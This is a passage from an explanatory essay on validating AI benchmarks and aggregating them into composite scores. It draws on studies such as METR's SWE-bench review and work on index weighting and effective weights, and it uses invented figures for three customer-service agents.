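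Item statistics can help the team choose which 20 items to read first, but they cannot replace reading them. If every system fails a SWE-bench task because its tests require a name that can't be guessed, the task's statistics look the same as those of a fair but very hard task. If the only systems that pass are those trained on the answer, the task may even appear to discriminate well, because newer and stronger models have often been trained on more of the web. If removing the faulty items changes the ranking, that counts against the original score.

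### Correlations with other measures

The team next checks whether the score relates to other scores as it should. Suppose it tests 40 agents with its own benchmark, a second customer-service test that shops already trust, and a quiz on legal trivia. It also records the size of each agent's language model on a logarithmic scale. The correlations below are invented.

| | Team's score | Second service test | Legal trivia | Model size |
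|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's score | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Second service test | | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Legal trivia | | | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The 0.80 between the two service tests looks like good convergent evidence, but the discriminant evidence is poor, because the team's score follows legal trivia almost as closely. Both correlations might simply reflect model size. The team can allow for size with a partial correlation. If r_AB is the correlation between scores A and B, and r_AS and r_BS are their correlations with size, then the correlation that remains after allowing for size is

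(r_AB − r_AS × r_BS) / √[(1 − r_AS²)(1 − r_BS²)].

The correlation between the service tests falls from 0.80 to 0.38, and the correlation with trivia falls from 0.75 to 0.10. So the team's score shares something with the trusted service test that it does not share with trivia, but much less than it appeared from the first table. If both correlations had fallen to about 0.10, the team would have had no evidence that its benchmark measures customer service rather than the general effects of size.

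The team can't do any of this with P, Q and R alone, since three points can produce almost any correlation by chance. It would need to test many more agents, so this check takes more work than rereading transcripts.

### Ability or model size?

With many benchmarks, psychologists would fit a latent factor model instead of inspecting the correlations one by one. The model treats each system's scores as the result of a few unobserved abilities plus error:

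x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of a system's p scores, f is the list of its k abilities, which psychologists call factors, and e is the list of errors specific to each test. L is a p-by-k table of loadings, which give the effect of each ability on each score. If two tests both measure customer service, both should have large loadings on the same factor, which is convergent evidence. The trivia quiz should have a smaller loading on that factor, which is discriminant evidence.

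Fitting the factor model does not show what a factor represents. Kearns discusses two earlier attempts with language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models and found three factors, and the one that explained the most variation had a correlation of 0.70 with model size. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and found one factor that affected every benchmark, which they named "Artificial General Ability" by analogy with human general intelligence. Human test-takers have no equivalent of a model's parameter count (the number of values adjusted during training), which anyone can look up and which affects nearly every score. A factor that raises all the scores together could therefore be general ability or mostly size.

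Kearns tried to separate the two using results for 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard, with sizes from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores came from 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Two subtasks that both require looking up the attributes of listed objects had a correlation of 0.93, so a total that includes both nearly counts the same thing twice. After Kearns allowed for model size, the average correlation fell only to 0.48.

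Kearns then fitted four versions of the factor model, each with five factors. Two had the usual form, and two added size as an influence on the abilities. In each pair, one version assumed that scores rise with ability in a straight line, and the other used an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory. The table shows how far each version departs from the observed data, as measured by RMSEA, a standard index. Lower is better, and psychologists usually accept values up to 0.10 and consider values up to 0.06 excellent.

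| Relation between ability and score | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.0876 | 0.0894 |
| S-shaped curve | 0.0623 | 0.0679 |

All four versions are acceptable, and the S-shaped curve fits better. Adding size makes this index slightly worse, but Kearns still prefers the versions with size because they do better on two other criteria, which improve when a model makes the observed data more probable and worsen when it has extra parameters. With the S-shaped curve, for example, adding size improves the Akaike information criterion by lowering it from 222,038 to 218,743.

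In Kearns's straight-line version without size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks share. In the S-shaped version, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37% without size, and 41% and 36% with it. So changing the curve removed the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. Kearns instead concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by ignoring size.

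The evidence that the dominant factor represents size is also weaker than it sounds. Size explained only 47% of the variation in that factor, and almost as much (42%) in the second. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the factor reflects size rather than ability, because larger models may really be more capable. A better test would compare models of about the same size that differ in their training. If a benchmark still separates them, and a second test of the same ability agrees, size cannot be the reason.

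Kearns also tested whether the abilities predict results on a subtask not used to fit the factor model. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method and 3.561 for predictions from size alone. Kearns's method beat the existing one on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference between the two methods was far from statistically significant, and a single subtask accounted for about 70% of it. It is also unclear how much independent evidence the 4,395 models provide, because Kearns removed only those with missing results. Ilić and Gignac had cut a similar list from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

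Kearns's study is good evidence that benchmark makers should check for size, and that assuming a straight-line relationship can produce a general ability that does not appear in a better-fitting model. It does not show that any of its factors is reasoning or another familiar ability. Kearns acknowledges that the next step would have to be a study designed to test a specific theory of abilities.

### Whether the score predicts useful work

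The check that takes the most work compares the score with the result people care about. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 software projects to review patches as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automated tests, and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted.

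The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. METR took this as a measure of how much such decisions vary, and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still on average 24.2 percentage points below their pass rate on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

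Some patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem, so passing them was a scoring error even if a pass is only meant to show that the model solved the task. The style rejections matter only if a pass is also meant to show that the patch is ready to use. They can also affect comparisons between models. GPT-5 had about as many passing patches (61) as Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but METR found its code quality substantially worse than theirs.

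METR counted every patch that failed the automated tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this, it showed the maintainers 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch in only one task. This result can be reconciled with OpenAI's audit, because with 27 tasks the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks that o3 kept failing.

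The existence of the gap is more certain than its size. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. If so, the 68% is too high and the adjusted figures make the models look worse than they are. The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after comments, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. There was some evidence that the gap was growing by 9.6 points a year, but the estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the leading model of each period.

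The study shows that people are wrong to assume, as they often do, that a model scoring 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of real software issues to the satisfaction of the code's maintainers. It gives no reason to abandon the benchmark entirely.

For the customer-service team, the corresponding check is a trial with real customers. Benchmarks of this kind often use a language model to play the customer. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared such simulations with real people in four countries on retail tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Agents also did consistently worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English.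 R's completion rate is only 8 points higher than Q's, so that gap could disappear if the choice of simulated customer affects the two agents differently.

If the agents with higher scores do no better than the others in the trial, the score fails as a guide to choosing an agent, however well it did on the earlier checks. The trial has to be large enough to show whether they do better. The margin of error on the difference between two success rates can reach about 14 percentage points with 100 customers per agent, and about 4 with 1,000.

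### Matching the cost to the claim

A benchmark maker might object that thorough validation takes too long and could end just as the benchmark stops being useful. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and gave up on it in February 2026, and the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. Validation also takes a lot of work. Engineers did about 5,100 individual reviews to build SWE-bench Verified and at least 828 more in the later audit, and some of the faults may still remain.

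The objection has force against a demand that every benchmark pass every test, but the amount of testing can depend on what the makers want to claim. For the customer-service benchmark, it might look like this:

| Claim | Checks that it needs |
|---|---|
| "On these 100 cases, Q resolved more requests within the rules than P." | Reread passes and failures for both agents |
| "Q handles this shop's usual requests better than P." | Also draw the cases from the shop's log, and use enough of them |
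| "Agents with higher scores are better at customer service." | Also compare many agents on other tests, including agents built on models of similar size |
| "This shop should deploy Q." | Run a trial at the shop and count the costs of mistakes; the shop can skip the comparison with other tests |

Some of these checks now take less work. OpenAI says that AI agents can find faults that were previously too costly to look for at scale, and its filter meant engineers didn't have to read 445 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The agents still need human help, since they flagged weak tests less than half as often as the engineers did. Bean and colleagues say that a small, carefully sampled set of items can support a claim better than a large, careless one, and that it costs less to run. If developers published their item-level results, other researchers could help check them. The comparison with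 real outcomes can also be fairly small, as in METR's study, which used four maintainers and 343 patches.

A benchmark's short lifespan is a better reason to skip the factor analysis than to skip the scoring check, because an automated test that gives credit for wrong work makes the score misleading from the day of publication. The customer-service team could reread all 300 of its transcripts in a week or two. If it can't do more than that, it can still publish the first claim in the table, provided the rereading supports it.

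## How weights and formulas change the result

Suppose the customer-service team rereads all 300 transcripts and finds every record correct. It can now trust its figures for task completion, rule compliance and efficiency, but still not the ranking, because that also depends on a formula the team chose by judgement.

### Three formulas, three winners

The team's weights of 0.5 for completion, 0.3 for compliance and 0.2 for efficiency put P first, R second and Q third. Someone who sees no reason to favour any component might use equal weights. P would score (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.767, R 0.777 and Q 0.783, which reverses the order.

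A much smaller change has the same effect. If the team moves 0.04 of the weight from completion to compliance, making the weights 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20, Q scores 0.785, R 0.781 and P 0.778. Few people, if any, could explain why compliance should have a weight of 0.30 rather than 0.34.

The team could also keep its weights and multiply the components instead of adding them. This gives a weighted geometric mean:

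score = completion^0.5 × compliance^0.3 × efficiency^0.2.

Now R is first with 0.780, P has 0.778 and Q has 0.767. In the weighted sum, a point of compliance is always worth 0.6 of a point of completion. In the geometric mean, its worth depends on the agent's results. It is worth (0.3 / compliance) / (0.5 / completion) points of completion, which is 0.90 for P and 0.44 for Q. P therefore loses a lot through its poor compliance, while Q gains little from its excellent compliance. R scores higher than both because it has no weak component.

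### What rescaling does

Many composite scores combine components in different units, such as dollars and minutes, so their makers rescale the components first. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied this problem in indices that rank countries and universities. The most common method there is min-max normalisation, which gives the lowest result 0 and the highest 1:

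rescaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

The customer-service components can range from 0 to 1, but the team might rescale them so that the agents' scores on each one span that whole range. P then has 1 for completion, 0 for compliance and 1 for efficiency, while Q has 0, 1 and 0. With the original weights, P scores 0.700, R 0.471 and Q 0.300. P's lead over R has grown from 0.010 to about 0.23, although no agent has done anything differently.

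The lead grew because rescaling divides each weight by the range of its component. A point of completion now adds 0.5 / 0.20 = 2.5 points to the score, a point of compliance 0.3 / 0.35 = 0.86, and a point of efficiency 0.2 / 0.10 = 2.0. This is equivalent to weighting the original figures by 0.47, 0.16 and 0.37. The agents barely differ in efficiency, but rescaling enlarges that difference, so a point of efficiency counts more than twice as much as a point of compliance.

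The result also depends on which other agents are tested. Suppose we add a fourth agent that scores 0.40 on completion, 0.70 on compliance and 0.30 on efficiency. It is clearly the worst of the four, but it widens the ranges of completion and efficiency, which shrinks P's advantage on both. Q then moves from third place to first.

| Formula | P | R | Q | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.790 | 0.780 | 0.775 | P, R, Q |
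| Weights of 0.46, 0.34, 0.20 | 0.778 | 0.781 | 0.785 | Q, R, P |
| Equal weights | 0.767 | 0.777 | 0.783 | Q, R, P |
| Geometric mean, original weights | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.767 | R, P, Q |
| Rescaled, original weights | 0.700 | 0.471 | 0.300 | P, R, Q |
| Rescaled after the fourth agent enters | 0.700 | 0.731 | 0.760 | Q, R, P |

If the team fixed the end points of each scale before seeing any results, a newcomer could not affect the others.

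The main alternative to min-max normalisation is standardisation, which subtracts the average from each value and divides by the standard deviation, so that every component varies equally. Like min-max normalisation, it depends on which systems are included. Paruolo and colleagues add that it may work badly when a few values are extreme, and that it makes scores from different years hard to compare if the averages and standard deviations change.

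### Nominal and effective weights

The weight written in a formula is called the nominal weight. People usually read it as the component's importance, and often choose it on that basis. In one method that Paruolo and colleagues describe, experts get 100 tokens and give more of them to the components they consider more important. But in a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo explain in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* that if the first component's weight is twice the second's, half a point on the first makes up for a whole point on the second.

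A component's effect on the ranking depends on both its weight and how much the systems differ on it. Multiplying each weight by the component's range gives a quick estimate of this effect. The result is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.100 for completion, 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 for compliance, and 0.020 for efficiency, so compliance can move the score slightly more than completion despite its smaller weight. P leads Q on completion and efficiency but trails on compliance, so its overall lead is 0.100 − 0.105 + 0.020 = 0.015.

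The effective weight is the share of the differences between composite scores that a component actually produces. Psychologists proposed a formula for it in the 1960s. If y is the composite score and component x has weight w, then

effective weight = covariance of y and wx / variance of y.

The effective weights always add up to 1. For the three agents, they are 6.6 for completion, −6.9 for compliance and 1.3 for efficiency. The numbers are large because completion and compliance almost cancel out, which leaves very little variance to divide by. The compliance weight is negative because, among these agents, those that keep the rules more often have lower totals.

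Paruolo and colleagues object that a negative number can't be a share of anything, and that the formula assumes straight-line relationships. They prefer the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. To calculate it, one groups the systems that have the same value of x, averages their composite scores within each group, and compares the variance of these averages with the variance of all the composite scores:

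S = variance of the average y at each value of x / variance of y.

S is the fraction by which the variance of the composite score would fall, on average, if that component were fixed. If the relationship is linear, S equals the squared correlation between the component and the composite score. Continuous data has no ready-made groups, so Paruolo and colleagues fit a smooth curve instead. Estimating S requires many systems. With only P, Q and R, each group would contain one agent, so every component would get a meaningless S of 1.

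Paruolo and colleagues calculated S for six published indices, including these four:

| Index | What the weights suggest | What S shows |
|---|---|---|
| *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, 2008 | The staff-student ratio (20%) matters twice as much as recruiters' opinions (10%) | 0.21 for the staff-student ratio, 0.54 for recruiters' opinions |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Income and life expectancy (a third each) matter three times as much as school enrolment (a ninth) | All four components lie between 0.78 and 0.84 |
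| Sustainable Society Index | "Sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" matter equally (two sevenths each) | About two thirds for the first, less than a tenth for the second |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | Health, education and income matter equally | All three lie between 0.84 and 0.90 |

The 2009 Human Development Index had unequal weights, but its components were so strongly correlated that they all ranked countries in roughly the same way. Paruolo and colleagues call its weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, some components were negatively correlated, so countries that scored high on one tended to score low on another.

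The makers of an index can't always fix this by choosing better weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give each component the intended importance, measured by squared correlations. For four of the five indices that add up their components, some weights would have to be negative, which would mean penalising countries or universities for doing well. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with positive weights. That solution required weights of 0.41 for "sustainable world" and 0.16 for "sustainable use of resources".

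Weights and S can differ even when a formula works exactly as intended. If the components are uncorrelated and standardised, S is proportional to the square of the weight, so a component with half the weight of another has only a quarter of its S. But squaring can't explain why recruiters' opinions had more influence than the staff-student ratio, because it doesn't change the order of positive weights.

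S is also never negative, so it would not show that compliance is negatively correlated with the total in the customer-service benchmark. This matters for a safety component, so it is worth calculating both measures.

### Counting the same thing twice

Standardising the components does not make them equally influential if some of them overlap. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work. She standardises all three and gives them equal weights. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are unrelated to either. The squared correlation with the total is

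1 / (3 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.23 for publications, and

(1 + 0.7)² / (3 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.66 for each of the others.

Teaching therefore has almost three times the influence of publications. The same would happen in the customer-service score if the team added a fourth component, such as the share of customers who don't contact the shop again within a week. That share would probably rise and fall with task completion, so completion would gain influence even if its own weight stayed the same.

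*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found strong overlap in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six benchmarks to rank models. Across 4,576 models, BIG-Bench Hard and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96. With equal weights, these two benchmarks made up a third of the total score, even though they ranked the models in almost the same order.

To express such overlap as a single number, Sha and Zhao split the variation in scores into independent directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the shares of the variation in each direction, the "effective dimensionality" is

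1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio equals 6 if six directions have equal shares of the variance and 1 if a single direction accounts for all of it. For two standardised tests with correlation r, it is 2 / (1 + r²), so two tests with a correlation of 0.96 would count as about 1.04 tests. For the six benchmarks on the leaderboard, it was 1.7.

When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leading model dropped to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. But nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. They also tried 10,000 random sets of weights on all six benchmarks. The leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. Many of these weightings were too lopsided for anyone to propose. When the weights stayed close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of trials.

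The model that ranked first under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. That was still in the top tenth, so the total score was enough to find a good model, but not the best one for mathematics.

Sha and Zhao point out that two strongly correlated tests may still measure different abilities, if current models happen to be either good at both or bad at both. Dropping one of the tests is then harmless when ranking these models, but future models might be good at only one of the two abilities, and the shortened benchmark could miss this.

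### Which cases go in

Anyone who averages over test cases is also choosing weights, because a source that supplies half the cases gets half the weight. Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affected the leaderboard's ranking more than the choice of weights.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison. It tests whether language models can tell how urgently someone needs medical care, on four levels from staying at home to going to the emergency department. The researchers ranked 12 models by accuracy on 527 clear cases from five sources. They then removed one source at a time. Separately, they gave the four levels of urgency equal weight, because emergencies made up about half the cases in the original mix.

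The 12 models form 66 pairs. Weighting the four levels equally reversed the order of 6 pairs and moved no model by more than three places. Removing the 180 posts from a Reddit forum reversed 8 pairs and moved GPT-5-mini from third place to eighth. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last under every change. Linzmayer and colleagues stress that the rankings were broadly stable, which is fair, but this could easily mislead a reader choosing between models in the middle of the ranking.

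HealthBench, a set of health conversations, supplied more cases (250) than the Reddit posts, but removing it reversed only 5 pairs. The models' accuracy varied more on the Reddit posts (37.2% to 85.1%) than on HealthBench (62.4% to 90.4%). Multiplying each source's share of the cases by its accuracy range gives 0.16 for the Reddit posts and 0.13 for HealthBench. So a source of test cases also has an effective weight, which can differ from its share of the cases.

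### When no total can follow both parts

If two components conflict, there is a limit to how well any total can represent them. Let s₁ and s₂ be two standardised measures with correlation r, and let c be any total, also standardised. The correlations of c with the two measures add up to the covariance of c with s₁ + s₂:

corr(c, s₁) + corr(c, s₂) = cov(c, s₁ + s₂).

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of c is 1, and that of s₁ + s₂ is √(2 + 2r). The smaller of the two correlations is at most half their sum, so it can't exceed

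½ × √(2 + 2r) = √((1 + r) / 2).

Adding the two measures with equal weights reaches this ceiling. Sha and Zhao prove the result for weighted sums of two measures, but the argument here covers any formula. The ceiling is 0.71 if the measures are unrelated and 0.99 if r = 0.96, so a total of two near-duplicate measures loses almost nothing.

For r = −0.64, the ceiling is √0.18, or 0.42, so a total that follows both measures equally well accounts for at most 18% of the variation in each. Sha and Zhao found this correlation between a mathematics test and a reasoning test called MuSR, but only in a selection of 188 models that overrepresented well-known ones. Across all 4,576 models the correlation was about +0.5, which puts the ceiling at 0.87. Both ceilings are approximate because the formula requires ordinary correlations and these are rank correlations.

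Among the three customer-service agents, completion and compliance have a correlation of −0.9995, which gives a ceiling of about 0.02. No formula could therefore rank these three in a way that reflects both how many requests they resolve and how well they follow the rules. Three agents are too few to show that such a conflict is typical.

### Trading good service against broken rules

A weighted sum lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. Statisticians call such a formula compensatory. This may be acceptable for completion and efficiency, since a shop might tolerate a slower agent that solves more problems. It is much harder to accept when the low score comes from forbidden actions.

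An agent that resolves every request, breaks a rule in half of its cases and has an efficiency of 0.90 would score 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.83, higher than P, Q or R. The formula also treats all breaches alike, so forgetting a required greeting lowers the score as much as sending a refund to a stranger.

Even a single accuracy figure can hide this kind of trade-off. In AcuityBench, when each model had to choose one of the four urgency levels, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 79.3% of the clear cases right and GPT-5-mini got 78.0%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro underestimated the urgency in 2.5% of cases and overestimated it in 18.2%, while GPT-5-mini underestimated it in 16.5% and overestimated it in 5.5%. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, even though sending someone to hospital unnecessarily wastes time and money, while telling someone with a serious condition to wait can be dangerous.

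The geometric mean makes it harder for a high component to offset a low one. The United Nations adopted it for the 2010 Human Development Index so that a country could not fully offset poor health with high income. But the agent that breaks a rule in half of its cases still scores 0.795 under the geometric mean, again higher than P, Q and R. The geometric mean is zero only if some component is zero, which here would require a breach in every case.

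Saltelli and colleagues describe a method that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. It compares systems in pairs. Each system gets the total weight of the components on which it is better, and the higher total wins. The size of each difference does not matter, so the scores need no rescaling and the weights do express importance. P is better than Q on completion and efficiency, so it wins by 0.7 to 0.3, and it beats R by the same margin.

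Condorcet's method prevents a large advantage on one component from outweighing small disadvantages on several others. But P would still win by 0.7 to 0.3 if it broke a rule in every case, so the method does not protect the shop from rule-breaking. To stop good service from making up for forbidden actions, the team would need to set a minimum standard of compliance that an agent must meet whatever its other results.

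### When developers work on the total

Once people care about a score, they look for the easiest way to raise it. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who might merge universities just because the most popular league table favours large ones. For a weighted sum, the most profitable component to work on is the one with the highest value of

weight × improvement / cost of the improvement.

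Suppose Q's developer wants to overtake P. Resolving more requests would be real progress, but Q would have to resolve 3 more in every 100 just to tie with P. Q already follows the rules in 95% of cases, so perfect compliance would add only 0.015 and again only tie the scores. The easiest option is to remove the step in which the agent asks customers to confirm what they want. If that raises efficiency from 0.70 to 0.78, Q's score rises by 0.016 to 0.791, and Q moves from last place to first.

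Removing the confirmation step will probably cause some mistakes. Suppose that in every 100 cases, Q now resolves one fewer request and breaks a rule one more time. Q is then worse on both of the components that the team considers most important, but its score still rises by 0.016 − 0.005 − 0.003 = 0.008, to 0.783, which puts it ahead of R.

If other developers do the same, all the agents will end up with similar efficiency, so efficiency will have little effect on the ranking even though its nominal weight is still 0.2. The score may also become a worse measure of good service, because agents can gain points by skipping steps that customers need. The team couldn't have detected this in a trial before publishing the score, because nobody had yet tuned an agent to the formula.

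## Choosing whether and how to combine the measures

The customer-service team can show the three components side by side as a profile, set a pass mark that every agent must reach on a component, or combine the components into one total. The best choice depends on what readers have to decide.

### Profile, pass mark or total

A profile suits readers who know what they need, or who want to find weaknesses. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to ranking countries, gives the example of an index of technological achievement that combines eight measures. Finland and Japan have similar totals, 74 and 70, but Finland scores 19 out of 100 for patents and 86 for the internet, while Japan scores 100 for patents and 21 for the internet. A minister in either country would learn more from the separate scores than from the totals.

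Pass marks suit decisions about permission, such as whether a shop should let an agent issue refunds. A total score is useful for choosing among many systems or following progress over years.

A profile needs no weights, but it can still lead to bad choices, because readers who have to pick one agent will weigh the components in their heads, and people are often bad at this. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which expert doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival.

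This is a good argument for a total when there are 40 agents and ten components, but a weaker one when there are three of each, because a shop manager can read and consider all nine numbers.

| Decision | What to publish |
|---|---|
| What should the developer fix? | A profile |
| May this agent handle refunds? | A pass mark on compliance, perhaps with others |
| Which of 40 agents should we try first? | A total, with the profile beside it |
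| Are agents getting better each year? | A total with a fixed formula, with the profile beside it |

### Must the components agree?

Before combining measures, the team should decide how they relate to the construct. For example, several maths tests may all reflect one underlying ability. A system with more of that ability should do better on all of them, so the tests should correlate, and a test that doesn't correlate with the rest is suspect. Dropping one of ten such tests reduces precision somewhat but doesn't change the construct.

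Task completion and rule compliance together make up what the team means by good service, but an agent can resolve many requests without following the rules. Dropping compliance would change the concept being measured, even if the remaining components then agreed better. Psychologists call components like these formative because they make up the concept, and call components reflective when they are effects of one underlying property.

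The distinction matters for a popular check called Cronbach's alpha. For k components, it is

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the components' variances / variance of their total).

It is 0 if the components are uncorrelated and approaches 1 if they rise and fall together. For P, Q and R it is about −101, because their strengths and weaknesses almost cancel out in the total. If the components were three maths tests, such a result would suggest that something had gone badly wrong or that three systems were too few. Three systems are too few here as well, but if the components are formative, the result is no reason to drop any of them.

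*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) describes an index that rates how efficiently organisations use AI models. Wong and colleagues work for Yasu, a company that helps businesses control their AI spending. The index's three components measure how much stored text an organisation reuses, how often it reuses each stored piece, and how little it relies on expensive models. Alpha was −0.70 on real data. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the components capture different aspects of efficiency, and they keep all three.

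They are right that a low alpha is no fault here, but it isn't evidence for the index either, because three measures that had nothing to do with efficiency could also have a low alpha. Each component has to be justified by what it measures, and one of them is doubtful because, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge, the index counts all use of expensive models as inefficient, even for tasks that need them.

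A team with formative components can still use correlations between measures of the same component. For example, if the team measures compliance with an automatic check and also has staff read transcripts, the two measures should agree.

### Where weights come from

If the team decides to use a total score, it needs weights for the measures. It might later fit the weights to trusted labels, but it has no such labels yet. The OECD compares several other ways of setting weights and concludes that all of them involve value judgements.

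Equal weights are the most common choice because they are easy to explain and hard to manipulate. However, the result still depends on how the measures are grouped. If the team splits compliance into refund limits, identity checks and privacy, and then weights all five measures equally, compliance gets 60% of the total weight, compared with a third if the team first averages those three parts into one measure.

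Expert judgement can reflect what the people concerned care about. Experts can divide a fixed number of points among the components, but the OECD warns that this becomes confusing with more than about ten or twelve. They may also give points to whatever seems most urgent rather than most important. Experts can instead compare components two at a time, which takes longer but exposes contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

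Statistical weights come from the pattern of correlations. They can prevent double counting when two measures overlap, but they aren't based on what anyone values. They also tend to give little weight to a component that doesn't correlate with the others. That may be sensible for reflective components, but in a customer-service score it could nearly eliminate compliance because compliance measures something the other components don't.

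The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each system the weights that suit it best. If system j has the value x_ij on component i, then the score of system s is the largest possible value of

w₁x₁s + w₂x₂s + … + wₙxₙs,

where no weight is negative and no system would score above 1 with the same weights. The attraction is that nobody can complain of unfair weights. A low score is also informative, because it means that no choice of weights would put that system first.

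A high score is much less informative. P gets a perfect 1 when all its weight is on completion, and Q does when all its weight is on compliance. R also gets 1, for instance when its weight is split 22 to 78 between compliance and efficiency. So all three agents tie for first place. An agent that broke a rule in every case could also score 1 if it resolved more requests than any other agent.

Wong and colleagues ran into the same problem. Seven of their 39 organisations got a perfect score, several of them by putting nearly all their weight on a single component. The rank correlation with the equally weighted index was only 0.14, and one organisation was 34th with equal weights but 2nd with its own. Wong and colleagues therefore compare each organisation with many random samples of its peers. This raises the correlation with equal weights to 0.54, but 36 of the 39 then score above 90 out of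 100. The method is reasonable for countries with different legitimate priorities, but a poor choice for a shop that wants every agent to follow the same rules.

The OECD applied five methods to the technology index, with these results for four of its 23 countries:

| Country | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Benefit of the doubt | Experts divide points | Experts compare pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
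| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 1 | 1 |
| Korea | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Singapore | 8 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Norway | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 16 |

Finland ranks first under every method, so a reader can accept its lead without choosing between them. Norway could rank anywhere from fifth to sixteenth, depending mostly on the weights.

### Ten equal domains and one zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses equal weights for a much more ambitious construct, artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains, such as reasoning, knowledge and visual processing, come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which is based on a century of research into how people's test results correlate. Each domain counts for 10% "to prioritize breadth". GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5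 (2025) scored 57%.

The theory supports the choice of domains better than it supports the weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, also distinguishes the theory, which was developed independently, from later choices about how to adapt the tests and weight them for AI. Although the domains have equal weights, the abilities within them can have different ones. Inductive reasoning counts for 4% of the total and planning for 1%. Avoiding hallucinations counts for 4%, so GPT-5 lost only four points for scoring zero on it.

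GPT-5 also scored zero in an entire domain, the storage of new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could get nine points for processing speed and none for memory storage. He asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to solve this problem with a different average. He uses the generalised mean of the n domain scores,

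M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p),

where a lower p makes weak domains count more. The ordinary average has p = 1, the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean has p = −1. Fourati's own measure averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1. Using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, he gets 58% for the ordinary average, 16% for the geometric mean, 0% for the harmonic mean and 24% for his measure.

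The geometric mean should be zero because one domain score is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, but the result then depends heavily on that number. With the current domain scores, replacing the zero with 0.0001% gives a geometric mean of 15%, and replacing it with 1% gives 39%, even though no memory test could distinguish a score of 0.0001% from one of 1%.

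Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on a hard reasoning benchmark, which is closer to his 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests mean different things, and a harder or easier benchmark would have matched a different average.

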